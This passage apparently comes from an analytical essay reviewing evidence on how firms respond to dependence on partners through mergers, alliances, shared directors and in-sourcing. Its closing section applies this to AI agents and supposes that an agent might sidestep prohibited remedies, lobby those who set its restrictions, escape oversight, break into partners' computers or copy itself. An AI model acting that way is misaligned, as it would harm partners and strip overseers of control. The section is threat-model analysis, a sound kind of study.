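The distinction resembles the earlier one between an agent that only wants to avoid losses and an agent with a dependence penalty. The second agent would pay more to replace the same partner. Suppose a supplier's failures cost its customer an average of $2 million a year. If the customer pays $1.5 million a year to own a supplier that never fails, we can't tell whether it only wants to avoid losses or also wants to be less dependent. Even if it pays $3 million, more than the failures cost on average, the reason might be fear of a hold-up or ordinary caution about large losses.

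Much of the evidence on mergers fits both resource dependence theory and transaction cost theories. Ahern and Harford (2014) found more mergers between industries with stronger customer-supplier links, after allowing for the industries' size, valuation, returns and concentration. They consider this finding consistent with transaction cost theories, but resource dependence theory also predicts it.

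Studies of completed mergers can test the efficiency explanation more directly. In *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency*, Blonigen and Pierce used data on individual US plants to compare changes after mergers with changes at other plants. Markups, which measure how far prices exceed costs, rose on average after mergers. They found little evidence that plants became more productive, or that the merged companies saved money by moving work to better plants or cutting administration.

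Amorim Cabaco (2025) looked at share prices around merger announcements and found that the buyer's competitors gained, but the target's competitors hardly did. If the announcements had been good news about the industry, or a sign that other companies would soon receive offers, the target's competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that a merger leaves fewer companies competing with the buyer, so those remaining can charge more.

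These results count against the idea that mergers mainly make production more efficient, but they don't show that companies merge to avoid depending on anyone. Two rival bakeries that merge can charge more for bread, but they still depend on the mill for flour. In early studies, mergers within an industry were most common when the industry had a moderate number of companies. Pfeffer and Salancik explained this as a way of managing competition, which has little to do with the risk that a supplier might fail. They argued that a handful of rivals can coordinate without merging by watching one another, while in a crowded industry a link with one rival makes little difference.

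Poor results also don't prove that companies make acquisitions to reduce dependence rather than to become more efficient. An acquiring company's share price often falls when it announces a purchase, and the textbook chapter treats this as favouring resource dependence over efficiency. But executives may also buy companies out of overconfidence or for personal gain, and an overconfident chief executive would make bad purchases whether or not the company was dependent on others.

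### How strongly dependence predicts each response

The broadest evidence comes from *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013), which pooled 157 tests of the theory. The table gives estimates from the paper's accepted manuscript, which covered 147 tests. A shared director sits on the boards of two companies, and in-sourcing means that a company starts making something it used to buy. Autonomy is a company's freedom to use its own resources without regard to what partners want.

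| Arrangement | Link from dependence to the arrangement | Link from the arrangement to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliance | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint venture | 0.07 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| In-sourcing | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Merger or acquisition | 0.09 | 0.00 (not significant) |

These coefficients are standardized, so the 0.09 for mergers means that when dependence is one standard deviation higher, merger activity is 0.09 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for a company's age, size and previous ties. All five links with dependence are statistically significant, but Drees and Heugens acknowledge that the effects are small by the usual standards. Before these adjustments, the average correlation between dependence and forming an arrangement was about 0.10, so dependence accounted for roughly 1% of the variation. An earlier review of transaction cost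 theory found similarly small effects, between −0.08 and 0.16.

The evidence supports a modest tendency for organisations to respond to dependence in several ways, and mergers don't stand out among them. In-sourcing has the strongest link to dependence in the table, but shared directors have the highest simple correlation, at 0.17, so the order may not mean much.

The paper's abstract says that all these arrangements make organisations more autonomous, which overstates the effect of mergers and joint ventures. Drees and Heugens had predicted that these two would increase autonomy less, because they tie up capital in one partner and are hard to undo, whereas a company can let an alliance expire and work with somebody else. They also report that mergers improve performance by increasing autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with a link of zero between mergers and autonomy.

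Companies also form alliances for other reasons. The link between alliances and legitimacy was 0.45, more than twice the link with autonomy. Legitimacy here means that outsiders see a company as proper and acceptable. A young company might ally with a famous one mainly to reassure its customers.

Nearly all the underlying studies are correlational, and the direction of cause is often unclear. Dependence may lead two companies to form an alliance, but years of working together may also make them dependent on each other. A company that already has plenty of autonomy may find it easier to attract allies. The statistical model accounts for some differences between companies, but we cannot use it to determine what would have happened to the same company if it had been less dependent.

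When a director who sits on two companies' boards dies or retires, the link between the companies breaks, usually for reasons unrelated to their dependence on each other. Researchers can therefore use these breaks somewhat like an experiment. If the companies had been using the link to manage their dependence, they should have appointed someone to restore it. US companies in the 1960s rarely did, and those more constrained by each other were no more likely to. Links with financial institutions followed a different pattern.

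Direct evidence on boards supports the same conclusion. In 1994, no more than 4% of the manufacturers among 786 large US firms had an executive from a major buyer or supplier on their board. This is unsurprising, because a supplier's executive who attended board meetings would learn how much the company was willing to pay. So the correlation between dependence and shared directors may have more to do with information, prestige or advice than with controlling suppliers.

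### When the other side can refuse

A company that wants to acquire another usually needs the other company's owners to agree to sell. In *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) argued that earlier researchers had missed the importance of this agreement because they treated dependence as one quantity. They separated mutual dependence from power imbalance and studied mergers between industries among US public companies from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers, while power imbalance was an obstacle to them.

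The bakery and the mill show why this might happen. The bakery has a strong motive to buy the mill, because it would lose 8 without flour. But the mill's owners profit from their strong position and would want compensation for giving it up, and the bakery can't put much pressure on them because they would lose only 2 without its business. If each side stood to lose 8 without the other, both would have a reason to merge and some bargaining power.

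A company that depends on a partner has a motive to absorb it, and the partner's dependence on the company provides the power to do so. A dependence penalty would strengthen the motive without providing that power.

The same problem can arise with milder remedies, such as finding a second partner, because the companies with most to gain from one may be least able to attract one. When US companies began to loosen their ties with investment banks, powerful companies, which could build relationships with several banks at once, loosened theirs more. Weaker companies had to keep a strong tie to a single bank.

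Casciaro and Piskorski's result doesn't fully match Drees and Heugens's pooled data, in which mutual dependence and power imbalance had the same average correlation, 0.10, with the formation of arrangements. One possible reason is that this average includes alliances and shared directors as well as mergers. A weak company might persuade a strong one to sign an alliance that preserves the strong company's advantage, even if the strong company would never agree to merge.

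How researchers measure power imbalance may also matter. Some subtract one party's power from the other's, and others divide. Wu and colleagues, who studied technology acquisitions, divided the stronger party's power by the weaker party's. If two companies would lose 8 and 2 without each other, the difference is 6 and the ratio is 4. If they would lose 80 and 74, the difference is still 6, but the ratio is about 1.1, and few people would call the relationship unequal.

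Another difficulty is that much of the older merger research compared industries rather than companies. Even if car makers buy a lot of steel and often merge with steel makers, the car makers that merged may not be the ones most dependent on steel. A later study of acquisitions by 51 manufacturing industries between 1947 and 1982 confirmed the link between dependence and mergers, and found that it was stronger towards the end of the period. But the link was weaker when the study defined industries more narrowly.

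A power advantage can also make the stronger side worse off. In *When More Power Makes You Worse Off* (2006), Piskorski and Casciaro argue that a stronger party gets a larger share of each deal, but its partner feels unfairly treated and makes fewer deals. They predicted that this effect would grow with mutual dependence, and the profit rates of American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported this.

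Suppose two companies make 100 deals a year worth 10 each and split the proceeds equally, so that each earns 500. One of them then becomes powerful enough to take 70%. If its partner cuts the number of deals to 60, the stronger company earns only 420. It earns more than before only if at least 72 deals remain. A company that can do less business with a stronger partner therefore has some protection even when it can't leave altogether.

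### Clients who leave after a merger

Taking over a partner affects everyone else who deals with that partner. Suppose a company divides its advertising between two agencies. If it fell out with one, it could give the work to the other and lose perhaps 2 units. If the agencies merge and the company falls out with the merged agency, it might lose 10 units before it finds another. The merger has made the company more dependent without the company doing anything.

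Rogan and Greve (2015), in *Resource dependence dynamics*, predicted that clients shared by merging firms would withdraw, and that their response would depend on the alternatives available, the value of the relationship and its history. Using data on advertising agencies, they found that shared clients did react to mergers, and that their reactions varied with the characteristics of the agency and the client. Greve explains in a plain-language article, *How Shared Interests Can Break Mergers*, that a client may see the agency as trying to gain power over it.

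Rogan and Sorenson (2014), in *Picking a (poor) partner*, studied the global advertising industry from 1995 to 2003. They found that an agency was more likely to acquire another if the two shared more clients. But the more clients they had shared, the worse the merged agency did, both because it lost clients and because it sold less to those that stayed. Buyers may have chosen these partners because shared clients made them look attractive, or simply familiar.

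A car maker that doesn't fear its agency's power might still leave if the agency, which knows its plans, also works for a rival car maker. INSEAD Knowledge's *Keeping Clients Post Merger* describes research that followed client relationships for three years after agency mergers. Close relationships were generally more stable than others, but they weakened when a merger brought competing clients into the same agency. Presumably, the clients that had shared the most with their agency had the most to lose from a leak.

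An agency that merges to secure its clients can end up with fewer clients. The earlier worked example left out this kind of loss. If other partners had responded to a takeover by withholding work worth more than 0.84, the agent would have done better to build its own capacity.

### What carries over to AI agents

Laws restrict some of these remedies, and companies have responded by turning to others. After the Sherman Act of 1890 restricted agreements between US competitors, many competitors merged instead. A 1950 act made it harder to buy competitors or suppliers, and companies that wanted to grow bought businesses in unrelated industries. An AI agent might respond similarly if its designer prohibited one remedy but left the penalty in place, as the agent in the worked example turned to other remedies when it couldn't take control.

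The best statistical evidence for a shift from mergers to looser arrangements is less clear than the history suggests. Drees and Heugens tested whether US companies responded to dependence differently after stricter merger guidelines appeared in 1992. Relative to in-sourcing, dependence became more strongly linked to shared directors (by 0.19), alliances (0.11) and joint ventures (0.10). Its link to mergers didn't fall, although their abstract describes companies as fleeing from them. Companies seem to have added looser arrangements without giving up mergers. The guidelines may not have caused the increase, since much else changed in business after 1992 and the stricter laws of 1950 and 1976 had no detectable effect in the same analysis.

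Companies also try to change the rules they operate under. US states whose local companies shared many directors were quick to adopt laws limiting hostile takeovers, in which outsiders buy a company's shares against the wishes of its board. Executives at these companies wanted the laws. An AI agent that could influence the people who set its restrictions would have a similar opportunity to get them changed.

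Owners limit what managers can do to make their companies more independent. In the 1970s, many companies diversified to avoid relying on one industry. During the 1980s, about a third of the largest US manufacturers merged or came under new owners, usually through hostile takeovers. Diversified companies were especially likely targets, and the new owners often broke them up and sold the parts. In the 1990s, many companies chose to rely more on others. Sara Lee, which made food and clothing, announced in 1997 that it would sell most of its factories and concentrate on design and marketing. Other companies in East Asia already made almost all of Nike's products.

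These companies accepted more dependence because it was profitable. For an AI agent, a heavy penalty on dependence would rule out that choice. The agent also has no shareholders who can sell it off. Its developer can retrain it or shut it down, but this is a check only if the agent hasn't escaped oversight.

Perhaps the largest difference is that a merger needs consent. The mill's owners can refuse to sell, and a court will normally back them. An AI agent that breaks into a partner's computer doesn't need the partner's consent, so the power imbalance that hindered mergers might not hinder the agent. Casciaro and Piskorski's finding applies best to agents that can only bargain, and is little reassurance about an agent that can use force or deception.

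A company that buys a supplier owns its machines, but the engineers can still resign and the workers can strike. The merger therefore replaces dependence on the supplier with dependence on the supplier's staff, which may be part of why mergers did so little for autonomy. Authority over staff also depends on the support of others. In Emerson's example, a dean can make a member of the faculty hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but would lose that support by ordering the same person to polish the dean's car. Software has no right to resign, so an agent that took over another program could come much closer to full control than a company does through a merger.

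Bringing a partner's work in-house may be cheaper for an AI agent than for a company. To make its own bodies, a car maker has to build a factory and hire people to run it, while an agent might learn a partner's job from its records or start another copy of itself. If so, agents might build their own capacity more often than companies do, and have less need to control others. They would still depend on whoever supplied their computing power, and each new copy would need more of it.
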